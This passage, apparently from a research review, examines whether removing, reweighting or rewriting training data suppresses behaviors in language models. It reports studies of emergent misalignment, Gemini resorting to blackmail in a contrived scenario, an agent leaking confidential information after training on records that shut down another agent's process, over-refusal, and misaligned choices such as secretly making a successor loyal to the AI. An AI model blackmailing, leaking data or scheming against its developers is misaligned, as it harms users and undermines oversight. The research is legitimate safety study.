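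Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the ratings whenever the full data had raised them. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, influence functions aimed at a concept direction worked best on all four datasets. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference, one of the quicker probe scores, was best on the opinions and medical data. In Llama, the probe scores generally beat ordinary influence functions. The simplest probe sometimes failed completely on the flawed math solutions. No single method was best in every case, and a developer couldn't have known in advance which one to use.

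These datasets are easier to filter than the career advice, because a method can do well just by telling bad examples from ordinary ones. For example, in Paulo and colleagues' mixture of good and bad advice, training on the 20% that WildGuard rated safest caused no misalignment, and neither did training on the 20% with the lowest influence scores.

*Concept Influence* also reports that Qwen's "evil" rating was about 1 after training on the full code dataset and about 10 after training on only the most influential part. A developer who tested only the full dataset might conclude that it was nearly harmless. Part of the increase probably came from leaving out the secure code that had diluted the insecure half.

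Removing whole themes also worked. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable subject. They scored the features instead of individual examples, then removed every example in which the most influential features were active. Targeting the concept direction again worked better than using ordinary influence functions, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

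The same work also tested removal on real data, the OpenAssistant conversations, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simplest probe ranked safest gave the same score of 67 with a rating of 0.8. This removed over four-fifths of the increase in harm, although the harm was small to begin with. Training on less data changes a model less, so measuring the probe's contribution would also require the rating after training on a random 5%.

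Filtering can also make fine-tuning less harmful and still leave a model much less safe than it was before fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) studies instruction data that weakens a model's refusals even though it isn't meant to be harmful. The researchers took 10,000 examples from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, removed the 20% with the highest estimated risk and fine-tuned several models on the rest. These models were generally safer than those fine-tuned without filtering. But in one case, Llama 3 fine-tuned on filtered Dolly data complied with 60% of the harmful requests in a test set, compared with 12.75% before any fine-tuning.

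### Toxic text in pretraining data

The experiments described so far all removed post-training data. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) removed pretraining data instead. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC influence functions to score each document by how much it promoted toxic writing. They then retrained the model from scratch without the highest-scoring documents.

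Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%.

Coalson and colleagues blamed the scores. High-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words like "the", which help a model write any text, toxic or not. A long document with one vicious sentence also got a single score for all its contents. The researchers therefore scored every token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless writing:

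*S*(token) = −(*g*ₜₒₓ − *g*ₛₐfₑ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

Here *g*ₜₒₓ and *g*ₛₐfₑ are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless text. The minus sign follows the convention used earlier, so a high score means the token promotes toxicity. The researchers started with the documents that contained the most high-scoring tokens and flagged those tokens and their immediate neighbors until the flagged tokens made up 2% of the training data.

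They didn't delete the flagged tokens. They changed the training loss to

L = −Σ log *p*(unflagged tokens) + λ Σ log *p*(flagged tokens)

With λ at 0, the flagged tokens remain in the model's context, but the model doesn't learn to predict them, which is close to removing them. With λ at 1, training teaches the model not to predict them. The main results use a λ of 1, so they don't measure the effect of removal, but Coalson and colleagues also tried a λ of 0 on Pythia-410M. They measured toxicity as the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

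| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Replace examples that contain banned words | 42.4% |
| Replace examples that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% |
| Ignore the flagged tokens (λ = 0) | 26% |
| Penalize the flagged tokens (λ = 1) | 8.5% |

Ignoring the flagged tokens accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement. It also helps explain why removing a tenth of the documents had failed. Ignoring just 2% of the tokens cut toxicity by more than half, so the toxic material was concentrated enough to filter, but the document scores were a poor guide to where it was. This makes it less likely that removing documents failed because the data contained too much toxic text. The two experiments used models of different sizes, but the models were about equally toxic without any filtering.

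Penalizing the tokens was much more effective than ignoring them, but it made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 20.8 to 21.9 for Pythia-410M and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama 3.2 1B. Coalson and colleagues expect this increase to shrink with more training data. They appear to have trained one model per condition, but the methods ranked in the same order in all four models they trained from scratch.

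### Using one model's ranking for another

Coalson and colleagues found that the scores transferred well between models. Choosing the tokens with a different model changed the share of prompts with toxic continuations by at most 4.5 percentage points. This saves a lot of time, because scoring a billion tokens takes 145 hours on an H100 with Llama 3.2 1B but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and a faster implementation.

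Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. In every one, removing the most influential 20% produced less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. But Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, like Olmo 3 in the earlier experiment, generally did better with their own scores than with scores from another model. Scores didn't reliably transfer better within a family, and scores that transferred well from one model to a second didn't necessarily transfer well in the other direction.

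The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two studies involve different tasks. An insult in the training text promotes toxic writing in almost any model, so a small model can be used to find insults for a larger one. Ranking thousands of pieces of bad advice by how much damage they do requires finer distinctions, and the ranking may depend on what each model learned in pretraining. Coalson and colleagues also trained nearly all their models from scratch on the same text, whereas Paulo and colleagues started from models with different histories.

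Even the need for filtering can depend on the model. *DataShield* reports that fine-tuning on the full Alpaca data did no obvious damage to Llama 3's safety but severely damaged Qwen2.5's. A shared blacklist of harmful training examples would therefore help catch obvious cases, but a developer couldn't rely on it to predict how removing those examples would affect a new model.

### Concentration and contrast

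Removal reduced the behavior most when a minority of examples pushed the model toward it and the remaining examples did not have the same effect. In the OLMo 2 preference data, that minority was the pairs that arguably had the wrong label. In the web text, it was a small share of the tokens. The career advice had no such minority, since nearly any few hundred of its examples would be enough to produce the behavior.

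The successful rankings also all compared harmful text with harmless text, which cancels out what the two have in common. Without that comparison, a ranking may mostly pick out examples that teach the model to write fluently.

These features don't guarantee success. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that for most of the broad behaviors it covers, no ranking method beat random removal.

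### The missing test of text matching

Paulo and colleagues, Goodfire and *Concept Influence* all retrained models on data filtered with several rankings, none of which used text matching. So their results can't show that influence scores or probes are better than a text search at choosing what to remove. *DATE-LM* doesn't show this either, because its toxicity test left out BM25.

The banned-word filter in *IF-GUIDE* comes closest to testing lexical overlap by removal. Coalson and colleagues found every training example that contained a word from a public list of obscene words, replaced the whole example with clean text, and trained again. Across four models, this cut the share of prompts with toxic continuations by 24% to 30%, with almost no loss of fluency. Matching words can therefore reduce harm, at least when the harm consists largely of using those words. With a classifier designed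 to detect subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, the filter's cut for Pythia-1B was 19%, compared with 59% for the influence-based method. The filter also used a fixed list, whereas an investigator's search starts from what the model wrote.

Bhalla and colleagues found a similar limit when they planted traits in training data and then tried to suppress them by filtering individual tokens. Filtering worked less reliably for diffuse traits, such as overconfidence, than for a habit of mentioning goblins, which consists of using particular words. The researchers chose the tokens using the model's activations, not a word list, but a trait with no characteristic words should be at least as hard to find by text search.

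The OLMo 2 preference data would be a good dataset for a proper test of text matching. Searching it for the words of a harmful request would probably work badly, because the search would return both pairs that rewarded refusal and pairs that rewarded compliance. Deleting both kinds could leave the model's behavior mostly unchanged.

A search of the responses might do much better, because refusals tend to use stock phrases. A developer could search for pairs where the rejected response contains a phrase such as "I can't assist with that" and the preferred response doesn't. This would take minutes and might find many of the pairs that the probe ranked highest. It would also find pairs that correctly discourage the model from refusing harmless requests, so the developer would have to check whether deleting them made the model too cautious. To test the method, the developer could remove 30,000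 pairs chosen this way, repeat preference training with several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing the probe's choices and from removing random pairs.

There is less reason to expect a text search to work for the bad career advice. The test questions are about things like swallowed bleach and ruling the world, so they share few words with advice on changing jobs, and any overlap would be mostly general vocabulary. WildGuard, which uses meaning as well as wording, had already failed to find a fifth of the data whose removal made a significant difference.

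## Removal tests in which the behavior survived

When removing data doesn't change a behavior, either the ranking missed the responsible examples or no small set of examples was responsible. J Rosser and Dohun Lee describe such failures in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first checked their ranking methods on data where they knew which examples were bad.

The researchers mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then ranked all 12,000 examples with each of four methods: EK-FAC influence functions, an activation score adapted from Goodfire's, a probe they trained on responses written to show or avoid the behavior, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, that read and scored every example. For each ranking,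 they removed the top 6,000 examples and trained again.

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation score | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Filtering with the judge worked as well as filtering with the known labels. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which may be noise. With 800 answers per model, sampling alone gives that gap a standard error of about 1.7 points. EK-FAC also removed more of the bad advice than the activation score did, yet left twice as much misalignment. Either it left the more damaging advice in place or the training runs varied a lot.

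This control shows that several of the methods can find bad advice and that removing it works. It was an easy test, though, because half the data was bad and the researchers removed half. Their main experiments removed only 10% or 25%. Even a perfect ranking would have left 4,800 pieces of bad advice after a 10% cut to this mixture, and Paulo and colleagues found that a few hundred can be enough to cause the behavior.

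### Seven habits of an assistant

The main experiments started from Olmo 3 7B as it was after midtraining, before any post-training. To save compute, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviors that became more common as a result:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
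- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Most of these behaviors are harmless, but nobody planted them for the experiment, so they resemble the ones a developer has to trace in practice.

For every behavior except refusal, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples reduced the behavior no more than removing a random 10%, whichever ranking method the researchers used. Removing 25% still left most of the behavior. One model trained on probe-filtered data cited ethical frameworks much less often. But on all the other behaviors it also scored like the model before fine-tuning, so the training run had probably gone badly. For both-sides answers, the researchers also removed increasing amounts of data in the judge's ranked order. The behavior declined, but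 no faster than with random removal.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model say the phrase less often. We can't tell from the percentages whether all 50 were among the 2,500, and the judge may have missed some because it was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user. A text search could have found all 50 in seconds, and retraining without them would have tested text matching directly.

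Bold type is just as easy to find, because the training text marks it with double asterisks. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks and trained a new model, which used bold in as many of its answers as the original model did.

That result is in some doubt. A reader who attempted a quick replication with an AI model's help reported in the comments that stripping bold from the right data did reduce bolding. The reader believed that the original experiment had stripped only the coding examples, although the post describes stripping all the training data. The reader also found bold type in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, whereas the original figures were 29% before and 96% after. Different test questions may explain the discrepancy, and the reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. But if 69% is right, fine-tuning added far less bolding than it first appeared to, so any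 filter had less to remove.

### Training on code alone

Next, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. If coding problems are enough to make a model present both sides of a political question, deleting the 2,500 most even-handed examples will not stop it. The tendencies to use bold type and validate feelings were weaker after this training, and refusal did not increase.

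Refusal was also the only behavior that filtering reduced, and the probe and the judge were best at choosing which examples to remove. As a reverse test, the researchers took the 25% of examples that these methods had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusals reappeared, and were more common than in the model trained on the full data minus its top 10%. The two tests agree, since removing highly ranked examples reduced refusals and adding them to coding data was enough to produce refusals.

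The model may have needed little training to show most of the other behaviors. Before fine-tuning, it often lost track of the question, and only 14.5% of its responses counted as usable answers from an assistant. In separate tests, the researchers started its reasoning with the word "Okay" and counted only the usable answers. Each change brought its measured behavior closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared. Part of what looked like a new habit was therefore just the model answering the question. A difference remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

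The shortened training weakens the whole experiment. It raised the share of usable answers to only 49%, compared with 98% for the version that Ai2 fine-tuned on the full data. Filters might work differently on a model that had learned its role properly.

Validating feelings is the hardest case to explain, because further tests suggested that fine-tuning taught it, yet filtering the fine-tuning data had no effect. Midtraining may partly explain this. Olmo 3's midtraining data included Tülu 3, an older fine-tuning collection that Ai2 also drew on for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so the model may already have trained on some of the examples that the filters later removed. Kyle O'Brien, who studies pretraining at the safety lab Geodesic Research, commented that a good deal of Olmo's midtraining data seemed similar to its final fine-tuning data.

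Rosser and Lee therefore repeated the removal experiment for two behaviors, starting from the checkpoint before midtraining and using four times as much fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. They also agreed with another commenter that their results do not show whether filtering pretraining data would work.

### Replacing an answer or dropping it

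Google DeepMind's interpretability team had run into the same problem with Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), the team studied three behaviors. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 when summarizing recent documents, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario that gave it the opportunity. It also expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

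The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the responses. The trained model doubted dates and blackmailed when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly did neither when they were the Olmo data's original responses, written by DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. The difference must therefore have come from the responses. Training on responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 produced rates of these behaviors that were roughly in line with those models' own. Distress, by contrast, hardly depended on which model had written the responses, but it fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's.

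The team then looked for small sets of prompts that mattered most. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date, and in 540, one of them involved roleplay. Changing the responses to the date prompts had a large effect on date confusion, and changing those to the roleplay prompts had a large effect on blackmail. Both sets gave the same pattern:

| Responses to the small set | Responses to all other prompts | Behavior |
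|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
| Small set dropped | Gemini | Present |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| Small set dropped | Olmo data | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's responses to 734 prompts ended the date confusion, but deleting those same prompts and responses had almost no effect.

Google DeepMind calls these prompt sets "sufficient and necessary". That is true of the choice between the two kinds of response, but not of Gemini's responses considered as data to remove. Let *C* be all the other prompts with Gemini's responses, and let *S*ᴳ and *S*ᴼ be the small set with Gemini's responses and with the Olmo data's. The effect of replacement splits into two parts:

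B(*C* with *S*ᴳ) − B(*C* with *S*ᴼ) = [ B(*C* with *S*ᴳ) − B(*C*) ] + [ B(*C*) − B(*C* with *S*ᴼ) ]

Removing Gemini's responses (the first bracket) had almost no effect, so nearly all of the change must come from adding the Olmo data's responses (the second bracket). Those responses suppressed date confusion that the rest of Gemini's data would have produced anyway. Gemini's date responses were not necessary for date confusion, but they were sufficient to produce it in a model that otherwise trained on the Olmo responses.

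So if a developer replaces bad answers about medication with sound ones and the harmful rate falls sharply, simply deleting the bad answers might not have the same effect. The Gemini results also suggest a remedy, since a few hundred good responses on the right topic can override the effect of thousands of others.

Blackmail had many possible sources. The team also tried sets of prompts involving refusals or the suspicion of being in a simulation. None of these affected date confusion more than a random mixture would have, but almost all affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts, in which one of the models had refused a request, increased blackmail. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that many kinds of response can pass on this tendency.

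The team describes these results as preliminary, and it found the prompt sets by guessing which topics might matter. The fully fine-tuned Olmo model is also a poor example of good behavior on blackmail, because it almost never noticed the opportunity. That objection is weaker for the version of Gemini trained on the Olmo responses, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions and was the least likely to take it after noticing it.

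### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Influence functions might have found better examples than guessing by topic did. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose examples with EK-FAC, an influence-function method, and then compared several ways of changing them. The main behavior they studied was abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer or rests on a false premise.

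They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3. For each model, they used influence scores to pick the 1,600 examples (2.5%) predicted to help abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to harm it most. They then trained again after deleting one of these sets, doubling its weight in the loss, or keeping its prompts but replacing its responses with stock sentences that either declined to answer or promised to comply.

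Deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should have increased abstention, but the effects were erratic and sometimes reduced it. Doing this with 800 or 3,200 examples did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting responses moved abstention in the intended direction, whether up or down, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers rewrote 1,600 responses so that they declined to answer.

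| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting random examples added just as many new refusals to the data as rewriting examples chosen by influence score, but had much less effect. The scores must have contained useful information, even though deleting the chosen examples achieved little. Many of those examples were questions with no good answer, so rewriting the responses gave the model relevant training. Rewriting examples chosen with a probe for unanswerable questions was less effective at increasing abstention. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the responses in those examples already declined to answer, which left little to change.

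The experiment shows where new responses would have the most effect, but not that the old responses there had produced the original abstention rate. If they had, deleting them should have changed that rate more reliably.

Luo and colleagues found the same contrast for refusal of harmful requests, which they tested only on OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a safety test, the model scored 84% with the original data. Deleting the 1,600 examples predicted to contribute most to refusal lowered the score to 83%, and deleting random examples lowered it to 81%. Rewriting the helpful examples so that their responses complied lowered it to 42%, compared with 63% for random examples. The ranking was therefore useful mostly when the researchers rewrote responses rather than deleted examples.

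Rewriting all the helpful examples as refusals mostly made the model refuse too much. The HarmBench score rose by about 2 points, but the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%.

The rankings carried over to other models fairly well. OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. In the three other models, rewriting the examples picked by the 1B model's scores generally worked better than rewriting random ones. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's own scores usually worked best for ranking pieces of bad advice for deletion. Choosing which examples to give a better response may be a less demanding task.

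### Enough examples left over

The simplest explanation for a failed removal is redundancy, as with the 100 stories about throwing away tablets. Blackmail in Gemini fits this explanation well, because several small sets of responses could each increase the blackmail.

If redundancy explains why a behavior survived, the behavior should disappear once enough examples of it are removed, and following a good ranking should take fewer deletions than removing examples at random. A behavior that appears after training on data with no examples of it would refute this explanation. The coding-only models come close to refuting it for both-sides answers and the liberal lean. Removing examples in the judge's order also reduced both-sides answers no faster than random removal did, which is hard to explain by redundancy unless the judge's ranking was nearly useless.

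### Examples too mild to notice

The remaining data may instead contain weak versions of the behavior that no filter recognizes. In the best example, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools. Some steps in these records were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario, the model leaked confidential information 4.6% of the time before this training and 24.9% afterward.

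Removing every harmful step from the records left the rate at 24.6%. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote harmless records from the start, the rate was 15.5%. Neither dataset contained harmful actions, so something in the apparently harmless steps of the filtered records must account for the 9-point difference. Dixit does not identify the cause, which might be the choice of tools or the order of the steps. Gemini wrote the records and a Llama model was trained on them, so the kind of subliminal learning that requires matching models is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment covered only one trained model, and the leaking test used a single prompt.

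Sycophancy may be another diffuse behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used Goodfire's probe method to remove 60,000 examples from preference data, twice as many as in Goodfire's main test, and sycophancy did not fall. The paper plausibly concludes that the cause is spread through the data, but a probe that ranked the examples badly would have given the same result. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples, as one would expect if small parts of many examples carry a trait.

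If mild examples in the responses cause a behavior, replacing every response with one from a source that lacks the behavior should end it. This worked for date confusion and blackmail, but Gemini's distress hardly changed with the source of the responses, so undetected examples in the responses are a poor explanation for the distress.

Commenters on Rosser and Lee's post disagreed about whether a person could find such examples. They discussed datasets that can give a model a fondness for Catholicism even after filters have removed every reference to it. One of the post's authors guessed that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight bias in every document. A researcher who had worked on such data thought the relevant features were scattered through the text in ways nobody could interpret. An easy test would be to ask experts to sort unlabeled documents into biased and neutral ones.

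### A persona that comes as a package

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many people who wrote its data, and that post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of them. If so, training on anything that makes the model act like an assistant could also bring out that character's other habits. Rosser and Lee think this is the most likely explanation for most of the behaviors they studied. It would explain why training on coding problems produced a liberal lean, and why the word "Okay" sometimes produced the behavior without fine-tuning.

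The persona explanation doesn't account for refusal, which coding problems did not produce. Google DeepMind's results also rule out its simplest version, in which any fine-tuning brings out the same character, because blackmail and date confusion depended heavily on who had written the responses. The three behaviors the team studied responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini" persona that is either on or off can't explain them.

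The coding-only result might also have another explanation. Other language models wrote the responses in Olmo's fine-tuning data, and their habits might show in how they reason about code. A developer could test this by having two models solve the same coding problems, one with a liberal lean and one without, and then fine-tuning on each set of solutions. If the lean appears only with the first set, something in those solutions carries it, and the idea that any assistant-like data is enough to produce it is wrong. A supporter of the persona hypothesis could reply that different solutions bring out different personas, but that makes the hypothesis very hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance which habits belong together.

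### Learned before fine-tuning

The persona explanation assumes that the model learned its habits earlier, but a behavior can also come from earlier training without being part of a persona. If a model had already trained on examples from Tülu 3 during midtraining, deleting similar ones from the fine-tuning data would not undo that training. Filtering worked better when Rosser and Lee started from the checkpoint before midtraining, which fits this explanation, as does the reader's finding that the model already used bold in 69% of its answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* likewise traces most safety-relevant behavior in Gemini to pretraining and fine-tuning combined, without separating the two.

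This explanation would be wrong if two models that differed only in whether they had trained on the suspect earlier data showed the behavior equally often after the same fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee's rerun is a partial version of this test. A model that skipped midtraining and was fine-tuned for longer still developed mostly the same behaviors, so most of them did not require midtraining. But both models had the same pretraining, so the rerun can't show how much the behaviors depended on pretraining text.

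## Tracing behavior to pretraining text

Before pretraining a large model again, a developer should find out whether the behavior comes from pretraining. They can start by comparing models whose training stopped at different stages, which takes much less computation.

Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data. It then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, a programming task that gave the model a chance to cheat, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones on nearly everything. Someone tracing one of these behaviors in Gemini could therefore mostly ignore the later stages.

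The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families, and one reader suggested that Gemini's safety training with reinforcement learning might be weak. The effects of different training stages can also be hard to separate. If an earlier Gemini model that had gone through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT responses, the new model could pick up its habits from them, much as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

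Another reader asked how the pretrained models score before SFT, which the comparison doesn't show. Those scores would be of limited help, because a behavior that first appears after SFT may have been learned in pretraining and only brought out by SFT. Separating the effects of the two stages requires models that differ in their pretraining data.

### A word list that worked

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that would lack knowledge useful for biological weapons even if someone later fine-tuned it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text about dual-use biology (research that could help both medicine and an attacker) in the pretraining data.

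To build the filter, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the project. A program flagged every document containing at least two of these terms. In an optional second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

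For the two main filtered models, the word list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In midtraining, the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents for one model, and the word list and classifier together removed 4.96% for the other. The classifier cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

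On the standard multiple-choice test of the models' knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead measures which answer the model gives the highest probability. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading hardly changed, although EleutherAI mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the stricter filter.

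This is some of the best evidence that a set of pretraining documents was necessary for a model's capability. Knowledge of one subject collapsed while the rest stayed intact, so general damage can't explain the result. The smaller amount of data can't explain it either, because removing a random 8% of the training data would leave about 92% of the relevant biology documents.

It also shows that a filter based on lexical overlap can choose the right data, though confirming this requires retraining. But like Coalson and colleagues' list of obscene words, the filter didn't start from a model's output. It removed tens of millions of documents, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

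O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching the filtered models false biology would work even better than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers familiarized the models with the subject and helped them pick up on clues in the questions.

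### Facts and dispositions

Pretraining filters have worked less well on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and other harmful text. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* likewise reports that filtering harmful content consistently made its models less safe.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents. A tendency to be rude, or to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data.

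This makes sense for word lists in particular. A paper about how a flu virus spreads between mammals has to name the virus and its mutations, and a model that isn't trained on such papers can't infer the mutations from the rest of the web. Overconfident writing, by contrast, has no distinctive vocabulary for a word list to match. Harmful text may also be useful in training, because a model trained on plenty of it may learn more easily what to refuse.

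A blocklist of blood-pressure drug names would remove the wellness blog, but also every leaflet that tells patients to keep taking their tablets. The new model might learn very little about medication and still answer confidently, because its training text would still include the car repair threads.

The distinction isn't absolute. Coalson and colleagues more than halved toxic writing by ignoring 2% of the training tokens. But they tested how a pretrained model continues a text, while the discouraging results come from models that had gone through safety training. A filter could make a pretrained model's writing less toxic and still leave a safety-trained model easier to manipulate.

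### Do stories about evil AI make models misbehave?

The web contains a lot of text, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, then behaves that way when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models the same size as O'Brien and colleagues'. Their baseline started from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. For comparison, they trained a model on data from which they had removed most text about AI, using another word list. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "RLHF", were enough to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The filter removed 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining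 documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating the remaining text.

The researchers also had language models write new training text. First, Claude Opus 4.5 turned articles about AI safety into 2,671 questions, each offering an AI a choice between a good action and a misaligned one. In one question, the AI can make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Other language models then wrote thousands of documents for each question, including mock news reports, research papers and science fiction. In one set of documents the AI makes the good choice, and in the other the bad one. Either set made up about 1% of the training data. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

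The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after SFT and preference training, without a system prompt.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
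| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The strongest comparison is between the models with good and bad examples added throughout training. The two sets of documents cover the same scenarios in similar amounts and differ mainly in what the AI does. The 42-point gap on the article questions is therefore good evidence that text about AI behavior can change how a model answers such questions. The good examples also improved answers to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

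The evidence that existing text about AI does harm is weaker. Removing it lowered the misaligned rate by 14 points before post-training, but by 4 to 10 points afterward, depending on the system prompt. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, and their error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. They also didn't train a control model with a random 9% of the data removed.

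The format of the test probably accounts for a small part of the gap. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. With most prompts, the models picked the first option 40% to 60% of the time. At 60%, position alone would raise the score from a true rate of 31% to about 35%, well short of 45%.

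Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that stories about evil AI in particular caused it, because the filter also removed neutral news, technical papers on neural networks and at least one podcast that mentioned conflict with another intelligent species.

Bad examples also don't always make the final model worse. After post-training, the model that trained on them throughout had a 27% rate of bad behavior, compared with 35% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behavior might make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the same kind of documents only in midtraining, the rate after post-training was 45%.

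Fiction itself may be a weak influence. In a separate test, the researchers added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These helped much less than the documents about specific dilemmas. Most of the text in these novels is about other things, and their AI characters rarely face a high-stakes choice.

Tice and colleagues also ran an experiment that can test elicitation. They fine-tuned their four main models on the same bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four developed emergent misalignment, and none of the pretraining conditions consistently reduced it. The model pretrained on very little text about AI generated text saying that society should strictly enforce gender roles. Text about AI is therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment. Whatever the bad advice brings out, the model can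 learn it from other text, perhaps text about people.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

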